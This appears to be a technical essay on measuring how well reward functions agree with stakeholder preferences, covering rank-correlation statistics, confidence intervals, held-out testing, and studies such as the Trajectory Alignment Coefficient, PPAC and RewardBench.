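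Intervals of this kind do not account for wrong answers. If a stakeholder presses the wrong button on a share e of the pairs, the expected tau is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, a reward function with a true tau of 0.80 scores 0.64 on average, and more answers only narrow the interval around 0.64. Asking some pairs twice makes it possible to estimate e from how often the two answers differ, which would be 18% of the time at a 10% error rate.

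### Separate pairs

The calculation is easiest when each run appears in only one pair, so that the pairs are independent. If the reward function orders a share a of N pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is √(a(1 − a)/N), as for any proportion. Tau is 2a − 1, so its standard error is twice as large:

SE(tau) = 2√(a(1 − a)/N) = √((1 − tau²)/N)

With 80% agreement on 100 pairs, tau is 0.60 and its standard error is 0.08. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.44 to 0.76. Narrowing it to 0.60 ± 0.10 would take 246 pairs, and ± 0.05 would take 984.

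For a given tau-a, ties reduce the standard error because a tied pair adds 0 instead of 1 or −1. With 80 concordant pairs and 20 discordant, tau-a is 0.60 and the standard error is √((0.80 + 0.20 − 0.60²)/100) = 0.08. With 70 concordant, 10 discordant and 20 tied, tau-a is still 0.60, but the standard error is √((0.70 + 0.10 − 0.60²)/100) = 0.07.

The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives a standard error of 0. A reward function with true accuracy a gets all N pairs right with probability aᴺ, so setting aᴺ to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on a. For 100 correct pairs out of 100, this gives an accuracy of at least 97% and a tau of at least 0.94. For 15 out of 15, the bounds are only 82% and 0.64.

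Pairs can share items even when nobody has ranked a whole list. The 100 pairs in the Gran Turismo study came from ten groups of five agents, so each agent appeared in four pairs. Treating the ten groups, rather than the 100 pairs, as the sample would be safer.

### Pairs that share runs

Ranking 12 runs gives 66 pairs, but each run belongs to 11 of them. If the reward function gives one run a badly wrong score, it can order all 11 of that run's pairs incorrectly.

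The effect of this overlap is easy to work out when the two orderings are unrelated and have no ties. Take any three runs. The first is above both of the others or below both with probability 2/3, and between them with probability 1/3. Its two comparisons therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Concordance depends on both orderings, so two pairs that share a run have a correlation of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Each pair shares a run with 2(n − 2) others, which makes the variance of tau

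(1 + 2(n − 2)/9) / N = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

Independent pairs would give 1/N. With 12 runs, the correct standard error is 0.22, while treating the 66 pairs as independent gives 0.12.

| Runs | Pairs | SE if pairs were independent | Correct SE | Separate pairs with the same SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 38 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 217 |

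When the number of runs n is large, the variance approaches 4/(9n), so each additional run provides as much information as a little over two independent pairs, no matter how many pairs it adds to the list.

### Why beating zero is not enough

Statistical software usually reports whether tau differs significantly from 0, which is a very low standard for a reward function. Of the 720 possible orders of six runs, only six have at most one discordant pair, so an unrelated ordering would score 0.87 or higher less than 1% of the time. The bottom-swap function passes the test easily, although it ranks an injury above getting stuck. With 12 runs, a reward function can reverse 18 of the 66 pairs and still pass at the 5% level, with a tau of 0.45.

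Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, note that testing whether a correlation is zero may not be interesting and that a confidence interval may be more informative. An engineer can choose the lowest acceptable tau in advance and check whether the whole interval lies above it.

Testing whether a coefficient is zero requires a different standard error when there are ties. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) derive it for large samples in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*. If half the runs pass a pass-or-fail reward and the stakeholder ranking is strict, the standard error is 13% smaller than it would be without ties for tau-a, 22% larger for tau-b and 73% larger for gamma. Because tau-b and gamma are also further from zero than tau-a, the choice of coefficient hardly affects the test. But using tau-b with the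 no-ties standard error makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### An interval for tau

When tau is well above 0, its possible values bunch up below 1, and a symmetric interval fits badly. The usual remedy is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near the ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + tau)/(1 − tau))

On this scale the standard error is roughly √(0.437/(n − 4)). The engineer adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two limits back to tau. For a tau of 0.70 with 12 runs, z is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.23, so the limits are 0.41 and 1.33, and the interval for tau runs from 0.39 to 0.87. The reward function could therefore be ordering anywhere from 69% to 93% of pairs correctly. With 12 runs, tau has to reach about 0.77 before the lower limit is above 0.50.

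Bonett and Wright took the constant 0.437 from work published in 1957. It applies to taus between −0.8 and 0.8, and to data that a change of scale could turn into a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. They cite a finding that the interval works reasonably well with more than ten observations, which 12 runs only just satisfy and six do not. They also calculated how many runs a 95% interval of a given total width requires:

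| Expected tau | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46 | 99 | 382 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 49 | 180 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 27 | 93 |

Twenty-four runs make 276 pairs, but a stakeholder with consistent preferences can sort the runs with about 80 well-chosen comparisons. By these formulas, the standard error for a tau of 0.70 is about 0.08 whether the stakeholder sorts 24 runs or compares 80 separate pairs. If the runs are shown as video, sorting requires watching 24 clips instead of 160. However, one wrong answer during sorting can misplace a run relative to many others.

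Pohle and colleagues criticize the 0.437 approximation, citing a 2002 demonstration that it can be inaccurate. They estimate the standard error from the data instead. In essence, they calculate a tau for each run by averaging over the pairs that include it. If s is the standard deviation of these individual taus, the standard error of the overall tau is about 2s/√n.

Two reward functions can have the same tau but different standard errors. Suppose each reverses 10 of the 66 pairs among 12 runs, for a tau of 0.70. The first ranks one run ten places too high and orders the other 11 correctly. Its standard error is about 0.27, because another sample might contain no such run or several. The second makes small mistakes throughout, with no run in more than two reversed pairs. The large-sample formula gives it a standard error of 0.05, which is too low because the formula omits a term that still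 matters with 12 runs. Including that term gives about 0.10. The 0.437 formula gives about 0.12 for both reward functions, which is about right for the second but far too low for the first.

There is little evidence that either method works well with only 12 runs. The smallest samples in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues have 50 observations. At that size, with the Fisher transformation and no ties, their 90% intervals for tau contained the true value 86% to 93% of the time. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) reports results for 95% intervals from a bootstrap designed to preserve ties. On partly tied data with 50 observations and a true tau of 0.25, these intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. The paper describes them as valid for samples over 100 or taus over 0.50. An interval from 12 runs is best read as a rough indication.

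A confidence interval also applies only to the coefficient it was computed for. Pohle and colleagues compared counts of two plant species in 100 plots of rainforest, with many tied counts. The 90% intervals were 0.03 to 0.21 for tau-a, 0.05 to 0.34 for tau-b and 0.08 to 0.50 for gamma. A reader who pairs a tau-b score from one paper with a tau-a interval from another will get the uncertainty wrong.

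### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in tau by simulation. A computer draws 12 runs at random from the 12 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates tau. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the tau values give the 95% confidence interval. The computer has to draw runs rather than pairs, because drawing from the 66 pairs would wrongly treat pairs that share a run as independent.

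Most resamples contain some runs more than once. Two copies of a run tie with each other in both orderings, which on average affects one pair in n, or 5.5 of the 66. Tau-a counts these ties in its denominator, so a tau of 0.70 falls to an average of 0.64 in the resamples. Software that breaks ties by file order treats the copies as concordant pairs, which raises the average to about 0.73. Breaking the ties at random adds noise, as Corsi and Urbano warn in connection with RBO. Tau-b avoids the problem because it excludes pairs tied in both orderings, and an engineer using tau-a can leave out pairs of copies.

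A smoothed bootstrap draws new values from a continuous distribution fitted to the ranks, so it produces no duplicate values. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) tested one on Spearman's rank correlation. The smoothed bootstrap's intervals were more conservative than those of the ordinary bootstrap, though about as long on average.

The bootstrap can't give a useful interval for a perfect score, because every resample also scores 1 and the interval has zero width. The Fisher transformation also fails, because z is infinite. A crude alternative is to divide the 12 runs into six separate pairs before looking at the results. If all six pairs are ordered correctly, the one-sided lower bound is 61% for accuracy, or 0.21 for tau. This bound is too pessimistic because it ignores the other 60 pairs, but it shows that a perfect score on 12 runs guarantees little.

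### Comparing two reward functions

Engineers often want to know which of two reward functions is better, so they need to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two functions' scores. Scoring both on the same runs helps reduce that uncertainty, because an unusually hard set of runs lowers both scores.

Scoring two reward functions on the same pairs can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose one orders 80 of 100 separate pairs correctly and the other orders 88, a difference in tau of 0.16. If they were scored on different pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.10, and the result could easily be due to chance. Now suppose they were scored on the same pairs, and only the second was right on ten pairs and only the first on two. The standard error falls to 0.07. The other 88 pairs don't help show which function is better, because both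 were right or both were wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur 3.9% of the time.

When the pairs share runs, the engineer can bootstrap the difference by calculating both taus on each resample. Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, simulated this kind of comparison with 10 to 100 observations. For Kendall's tau, the bootstrap was too conservative in small samples and when the two predictors were strongly correlated, so it missed real differences. Two candidate reward functions for the same task will often be strongly correlated.

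They propose a swap test instead. Each round swaps the two reward functions' ranks for each run with probability 1/2, then recalculates the difference in tau. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the original, counting the original as one of the rounds. In their simulations, this test kept its false alarm rate at 5% and found more real differences than the bootstrap.

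Mrkvička and Radimský call the test exact, but it is exact only if equally good predictors are interchangeable. Their simulated predictors were, but real reward functions may not be, since one can make many small errors and another a single large one and both have the same true tau. The swaps can also create ties, although Mrkvička and Radimský say they don't. For example, top-swap ranks run B first and bottom-swap ranks run A first, so exchanging only run A's ranks leaves top-swap with both runs in first place. The test still looks like a sensible choice for small samples, but its p-values are approximate.

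### Fewer effective observations at the top

Extra runs make an unweighted tau more precise because every run counts equally. A top-weighted score depends mainly on a few runs near the top, so adding lower-ranked runs helps less. The table shows the standard deviation of each coefficient for unrelated orderings, with no ties and with weights taken from one ranking.

| Runs | Tau | AP correlation | Weighted tau, sum of 1/rank | Weighted tau, product of 1/rank² |
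|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Additive hyperbolic weights make the score for 12 runs about as noisy as ordinary tau for eight, and the score for 1,000 runs about as noisy as ordinary tau for 48. If each pair is instead weighted by the product of its two runs' 1/rank² values, the noise never averages out as runs are added, because the comparison between the top two runs always carries at least about 31% of the total weight.

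AP correlation gives every position below the first equal weight, so it does as well as tau in this table. It is still sensitive to mistakes at the top. Swapping the top two of 12 runs lowers AP correlation by 0.18 and tau by only 0.03.

RBO has the same limitation as the steeper weights, because the first few ranks carry the same large share of the weight however many runs the archive holds. An engineer can get a more precise RBO by collecting several lists, for example one for each of 20 situations the robot may face, and averaging their scores. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the 20 scores divided by √20.

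The bootstrap is awkward for all these scores because each run is missing from about 35% of resamples of 12 runs. When the best run is missing, another takes its place and its weight. Their expected values, unlike tau's, can also change with the length of the list, since the best of 12 runs is usually less exceptional than the best of 100. A weighted score from 12 runs should therefore not be compared directly with one from 100. Lombardo estimated the mean and variance of some weighted coefficients by simulation at various lengths, having found exact calculation too laborious for long lists.

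### How many trajectories the TAC needed

Muslimani and colleagues tested how well a small set of trajectories can replace a large one. They used Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. The task's measure of success, time spent without hunger, stood in for the expert's preferences. They took 31 reward functions that people had written for an earlier study and added variants to make 54. They calculated the TAC of each function on a small subset of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, and measured the Kendall correlation between the two lists of scores. They repeated this 50 times for each subset size.

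| Trajectories in the subset | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

They conclude that a small, well-chosen set of trajectories can give reliable estimates, and they used 12 in their user study. The experiment does support using small sets to choose between reward functions. Without ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that 12 trajectories put about 91% of the pairs of reward functions in the same order as 1,200 did. With 25 trajectories, about 96% of the pairs were in the same order.

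The correlation measures how stable the order of the reward functions is, not the error in any one score. If a subset made every TAC 0.2 too high, the correlation would still be 1. Such shared errors are likely because all 54 reward functions were scored on the same trajectories each time. An engineer who has one reward function with a TAC of 0.70 from 12 trajectories can't use the figure of 0.83 to judge how accurate that TAC is. Its confidence interval is still roughly 0.39 to 0.87.

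The reward functions also varied a lot in quality, which makes them easier to order. For the ones the researchers picked for the user study, the trained agents' average final performance ranged from about 1 to 52, where the best possible policy scores about 96. Twelve trajectories would probably do worse at separating two careful drafts of the same reward function. An engineer has only one subset, so the standard deviation matters too. At 12 trajectories, a correlation near 0.72 would be only one standard deviation below average.

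### Hand-picked runs

All of these intervals assume that the runs are a random sample from some population. Engineers often choose the runs deliberately, because a random sample of a competent robot's runs might contain no accidents. Muslimani and colleagues drew four trajectories at random from each of the low, medium and high performance bands. This gives a varied test set, but the mix doesn't match what any one agent would produce.

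The mix can change tau considerably. Suppose a reward function orders 95% of pairs correctly when the runs come from different bands and 60% when they come from the same band. With four runs in each of three bands, 48 of the 66 pairs are between bands, so its accuracy is 85% and its tau is 0.71. If a trained robot instead produces 90% of its runs in the high band and 5% in each of the other two, most random pairs fall within the high band, and the same reward function has an accuracy of 66% and a tau of 0.33.

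If the engineer knows how common each band is in practice, they can weight the separate accuracies to match, and the bootstrap should draw runs within each band. If somebody picked the individual runs by hand, there is no population to generalise to. The score then describes only those runs, and a list of the wrongly ordered pairs is more useful than an interval.

### Tuning and held-out comparisons

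A score also stops being a fair estimate once someone has used it to improve the reward function. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants tuned eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of video clips. Those who saw the TAC changed the weights 44 times on average.

Fifteen pairs are too few to test eight weights fitted to them. The return is a weighted sum of eight features, so the weights match an answer whenever the weighted sum of the feature differences has the right sign. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the number of answer patterns that some choice of weights can match. For 15 pairs and eight weights, that number is at most 19,816 of the 32,768 possible patterns, or 60%. If the expert had tossed a coin for every pair, the chance that some set of weights would reach a perfect TAC could still be as high as 60%. With all 148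 pairs that the expert labelled, that chance would be practically zero.

The remedy is to set some comparisons aside before tuning starts and score the final reward function on them once. In the Lunar Lander study, the 133 labelled pairs that participants did not see could serve this purpose. For a tau of 0.70, 133 separate pairs would give a standard error of 0.06. If the engineer looks at the held-out score and then adjusts the weights, those pairs become part of the tuning set, and the next check needs new ones.

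The split has to separate runs as well as pairs. If run A was in the tuning set, a held-out pair that includes A is not an independent test, because the engineer has already adjusted A's return. Dividing 12 ranked runs into two groups of six leaves 15 pairs for tuning, 15 for testing, and 36 that are unusable because they have one run in each group. With so few runs, it is usually better to tune on all 12 and ask the stakeholder to compare new ones afterwards.

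## What agreement scores have predicted about trained behaviour

Engineers score a reward function before training to predict how an agent trained on it will behave. Testing that prediction means training agents on many reward functions and comparing their behaviour with the scores. Few researchers have done this because it takes a lot of computation. The tests of the TAC used simulated tasks, and each user study had 11 practitioners. There is more evidence about language models, mostly on pairwise accuracy.

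### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC in Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions and chose the one they thought better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They made four choices with no help, four with each function's TAC, and four with the TAC and a plot of where the rankings differed. A choice was successful if the chosen function trained better agents than the other, both at the end of training and over the whole course of training.

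The practitioners succeeded 65% of the time unaided, 93% with the TAC and 95% with the TAC and the plot. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing unaided. With the TAC, they rated the work as less demanding (1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale) and took about half as long. The difference in time was not statistically significant, and it does not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

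The design made success with the TAC more likely because the researchers ranked the trajectories and judged the trained agents by the same measure, the number of steps the agent spent without hunger. They did not use a human expert. An expert might make mistakes or care about something else, which would weaken the link between the score and the result.

In 11 of the 12 pairs that participants chose between, one reward function trained agents that averaged about 30 to 52 steps without hunger, and the other trained agents that averaged one or two. Each reward function consists of four numbers, and in all 11 pairs the second number is positive in the worse function and zero or negative in the better one. Three participants made no mistakes even without help. The study is good evidence that the TAC can help practitioners avoid reward functions that fail almost completely, but it provides little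 evidence about choosing between two that both work.

### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani and colleagues gave eleven practitioners a harder task: tuning the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's choice in each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the TAC, which updated after each change to the weights.

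The five people without the TAC could have worked it out by counting the pairs in which the expert's choice had the higher return, so the study measures the benefit of seeing that count as a single number.

The researchers trained five agents on each person's final reward function and recorded 125 landing attempts. The mean success rate was 0.63 with the TAC and 0.20 without it. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.08. All the successful landings in the group without the TAC came from one person's reward function, so the individual results, ranked by score, are more informative than the means.

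| TAC | Did this person see the TAC? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The tau-b between the two columns is 0.51, which is only just distinguishable from chance with 11 reward functions. The four lowest scores all belong to functions that never produced a successful landing. Above 0.61, the score predicts success much less well. These scores appear to cover all 148 expert-labelled pairs, since a value such as 0.68 can't come from 15 pairs without ties. If so, the functions that scored 0.61 and 0.62 differ by about one pair, yet one never produced a landing on the pad and the other always did.

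The function that scored 0.73 rewards only a safe landing, with every other weight set to zero. An untrained lander probably crashes nearly every time, so the agent would have had very little reward to learn from. The function's poor result may reflect the difficulty of training more than the ordering.

The reward function supplied with Lunar Lander has a TAC of only 0.62, but agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. The expert's preferences may explain this. The expert preferred the more efficient of two successful landings, and preferred crashing quickly to hovering for a long time before crashing anyway, because a quick crash saved fuel. A reward function can get many of those pairs wrong and still train an agent to land, so part of the mismatch comes from measuring success only by where the craft touched down.

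### Filtering reward functions before training

Ma and colleagues used the TAC to filter reward functions without a person in the loop at that step. A language model wrote ten reward functions for Gran Turismo 7, and the system kept the five with the highest TAC. It then trained an agent on each, asked a vision-language model to compare the agents in pairs, and added the ten judgments to the data for the next round's filter.

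To test the filter, Ma and colleagues pooled 400 of these judgments and calculated the TAC on random subsets of different sizes. They checked how often the reward function with the higher TAC had trained the agent that the model preferred. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 judgments or more. In the main experiment, which ran for four rounds, the filter had at most 30 judgments, so they conclude that it probably contributed little to their results.

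Sampling error would explain much of this. For separate pairs and a true score of 0.50, the standard error of the TAC is 0.16 with 30 judgments and 0.09 with 100. The generated reward functions were also hard to tell apart, because they correlated almost perfectly with the best one among them once the researchers adjusted the weights.

The test probably overstates how well the TAC predicts, because the judgments used for scoring came from the same 400 that Ma and colleagues were trying to predict. Suppose the model prefers agent 1 to agent 2. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward function, so function 1 will usually give agent 1's drive the higher return, and function 2 will usually favour agent 2's. Function 1 then agrees with the judgment and function 2 does not, so including this pair in the scoring data raises function 1's TAC relative to function 2's and makes the correct prediction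 more likely. A fairer test would leave out every judgment that involves either agent.

The same paper compared the generated reward functions with the one that experts had refined for GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. Similarity to the expert reward was a poor predictor of racing performance. Its correlation with finishing place was only −0.18, where a lower place number is better.

### A distracting bonus that the TAC missed

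Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise comparison is too coarse to separate good reward functions from moderately good ones. They tested this on DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In each task, they started from the true reward and added a small or large bonus for something irrelevant, such as reaching a particular square or keeping the body at a certain height.

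Their alternative is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It compares how a reward function ranks a series of policies that improve step by step. The method first trains a policy to copy the worse runs in the data, then uses the expert's runs to estimate how good each action is. Each step makes better actions more likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / α)

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, and α controls the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that every exact step improves the policy, so they know the correct order without asking anyone. For each starting state, they rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward. PPAC is the average Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation of ranks) between this ranking and the correct order.

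| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small distracting bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large distracting bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The reward with the large bonus got a perfect TAC score, but every pair compared a run by an expert agent with a run by a half-trained one. The expert did so much better on the real task that the bonus never changed which run had the higher return. Similarly, both robot reward functions with swapped neighbours get a perfect tau on the nine pairs that compare a delivery with a failure. PPAC ranked intermediate policies, five in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah, and these were close enough in performance for the bonus to change their order.

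I think the choice of pairs is the better explanation. If a Spearman correlation is below 1, at least one pair of policies is in the wrong order, so tau on those policies would be below 1 too. Counting pairs would therefore have detected every error that PPAC detected. Reporting the TAC on the intermediate policies would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not report it.

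Their own variants of PPAC also support this. Both kept the Spearman correlation but generated the policies differently, and the statistic lost most of its ability to detect the bonus. One variant added noise to a copy of the expert, and in DoorKey it scored the true reward at 0.83 and the large bonus at 0.81. The other used checkpoints from an imitation learning method, and in HalfCheetah it scored them at 0.98 and 0.95.

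The complaint about coarseness is partly right, because with only five pairs for each DoorKey task, the TAC can take just six values without ties. But the TAC also failed to detect the bonus in HalfCheetah, which had 50 pairs.

PPAC needs near-optimal expert runs, enough data to estimate the value of each action, and a way to run the intermediate policies. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score is meaningful only for behaviour that the recorded runs cover. The comparison also relies on an order of quality that they built into the five reward functions, rather than on the behaviour of agents trained with each. An easier way to fix the TAC would be to include a run that collects the bonus and ignores the real task.

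### Training a reward model on the score

Tuning the Lunar Lander weights took dozens of changes even with the TAC, so Muslimani and colleagues automated the work with Soft-TAC, the smooth, tanh-based version of the score. Training minimises 1 minus the Soft-TAC score.

The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy, which converts the difference in return between two runs into a probability that the person prefers one of them, and then makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the model gives the run that the person rejected a return 3 points higher than the other, the slope of the loss, which determines the strength of the correction, is 0.95 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under Soft-TAC with α = 1. The small slope is useful if the person pressed the wrong button, but it makes Soft-TAC slow to correct the model if the model is wrong.

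Muslimani and colleagues prove that if some available reward function fits every preference, then in the limit of large α the training loss is lowest for exactly the functions that fit every preference. The proof does not guarantee that training will find one. They also trained agents on the learned rewards and compared them with agents trained on each task's built-in reward.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Built-in reward |
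|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (a robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, fastest lap | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |
| Gran Turismo, collisions, aggressive style | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Gran Turismo, collisions, timid style | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

In the first three tasks, the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy could be due to chance, and both methods fell well short of the built-in reward. Soft-TAC clearly improved lap time, and its agents left far fewer laps unfinished, an average of 1.2 compared with 11 for cross-entropy. In the aggressive style, Soft-TAC agents left the track about twice as often as cross-entropy agents but did not achieve better finishing positions.

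The racing results also show how poorly the TAC can predict the effect of a weight. For fast driving, the researchers learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed. Cross-entropy set it to about 0.5 and Soft-TAC to about 7. The resulting reward functions had TACs of 0.965 and 0.97, a difference of a few pairs out of 1,429, but the agents trained with them had lap times seven seconds apart. The higher weight hardly changed the order of the recorded laps, but it made speed more rewarding relative to everything else the reward function measured.

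For timid driving, the Soft-TAC rewards had TAC scores between −0.24 and −0.27, so they ordered most of the expert's pairs wrongly. Yet agents trained on them collided, tried to overtake and left the track less often than agents trained on the built-in reward. Rejecting every reward function with a negative TAC would have ruled out these rewards.

The likely cause is that the method could adjust only the weights for overtaking and collisions. The fixed parts of the reward, such as progress along the track, may have given the aggressive runs higher returns whatever those two weights were. Raising the collision penalty would then fail to reverse the order of most pairs but could still make an agent more careful. For every reward, the researchers also selected the saved agents that best showed the intended style, so the results describe what each reward could produce rather than what it usually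 produced.

### Why the training pairs can't test the result

A reward model trained to maximise the TAC needs a test on new pairs, just as hand-tuned weights do.

Even choosing among finished reward functions can inflate a score. Suppose an engineer tests 20 reward functions on the same 50 separate pairs. Each function would order 80% of all possible pairs correctly, for a true tau of 0.60, and their errors are independent. By luck, the best of the 20 will on average order about 90% of the 50 pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.80. On 50 new pairs, its expected tau is 0.60. Training searches through many more than 20 sets of weights, although similar weights make similar errors.

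The learned Lunar Lander rewards scored 0.81 to 0.88 on the expert's 148 pairs, compared with 0.24 to 0.81 for the rewards that people tuned. The comparison gives the learned rewards an advantage, because they were trained on all 148 pairs while the people saw only 15. This advantage is probably modest with eight weights, but it could be large for a neural network with thousands.

Pairs used to decide when to stop training also can't serve as the final test. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, stopped when the TAC, the accuracy and the loss had not improved for 50 rounds.

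### Accuracy and training results for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learned from people's preferences guides a language model's training. RewardBench, a widely used test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The test became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in RLHF.

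*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. The new scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling. This correlation is reassuring but not surprising, since picking one answer out of four is best-of-n sampling with n = 4.

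Malik and colleagues describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal for PPO training. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families. They therefore advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Training compares the rewards of answers that the language model already tends to write. If those rewards are nearly equal, the model gets little indication of which answers to write more often. The paper measures this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

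(reward variance)^(−1/3)

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that before training the delivery robot makes a slow delivery (B) half the time and returns without delivering (D) the other half. Two reward functions rank all six runs correctly.

| Reward function | A | B | C | D | E | F | Variance before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.25 |
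| Narrow middle | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.00000025 |

Both reward functions have a tau of 1. The variance of the second is a million times smaller, so the lower limit on its training time is 100 times higher. No rank statistic calculated on these six runs can detect the difference. An engineer can detect it without a stakeholder by recording some runs of the untrained agent and measuring the spread of their returns. The engineer should compare that spread with the full range of rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

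The paper also proves that a language model can learn faster from a reward model that puts almost no pairs in the right order than from a perfectly accurate one. The proof covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model sometimes led to better results than the true reward because its rewards had higher variance. A model may therefore learn slowly even from a reward function that represents the stakeholder's wishes exactly.

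Reward variance depends on the answers a particular language model tends to produce, so the best reward model can differ between language models. This is consistent with the effect of model families in RewardBench 2, although that effect could have other causes.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that high accuracy on familiar kinds of data does not necessarily lead to good behaviour after training. The weak correlations that Shang and colleagues found for harm-aware accuracy also suggest that accuracy alone does not reliably predict that behaviour.

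### Near-perfect agreement with a bad result

Regret is how much worse the agent's behaviour is than the best available behaviour, by the stakeholder's standard. A reward function can order nearly every pair correctly and still cause the largest possible regret. If it ranks the worst of n runs first and the others in the right order, it gets n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs wrong, a share of 2/n. With 1,000 runs, the pairwise accuracy is 99.8% and tau is 0.996, but an agent that maximises the reward chooses the worst run.

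A reward function with low accuracy can also lead to good behaviour. If it ranks the best run first and the rest in reverse order, its pairwise accuracy is only 2/n, or 0.2% with 1,000 runs, but an agent that can always produce the top-ranked run would have no regret.

Random test data can easily miss such errors. If one run in 1,000 shows the behaviour that the reward function overrates, a sample of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of including it, and the engineer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Because training reinforces behaviour with a high return, behaviour that was rare in the test may then become common.

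How common the overrated behaviour becomes depends on the strength of training. In the formula from the discussion of top weighting, training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^(u/β) and rescales. If the overrated behaviour scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the behaviour starts with a probability of 0.1%, its probability rises to 0.7% with β = 0.5 and to 96% with β = 0.1. The reward function and its agreement score are the same in both cases. Keeping the agent close to its original behaviour limits the damage, but it also limits how much the agent can improve.

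Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove a related result for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features. They compare the learned weights with the user's true weights using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. For any value below 1, the loss in reward has no upper limit across all possible tasks. A tiny change in the weights can make the robot switch to a different route, and one cannot tell from the weights alone how much worse that route is.

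In one example, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true weights. On one route, the user loses 0.08 points of reward under the first estimate and 0.52 under the second. On another route, the user loses 0.17 points under the first and none under the second.

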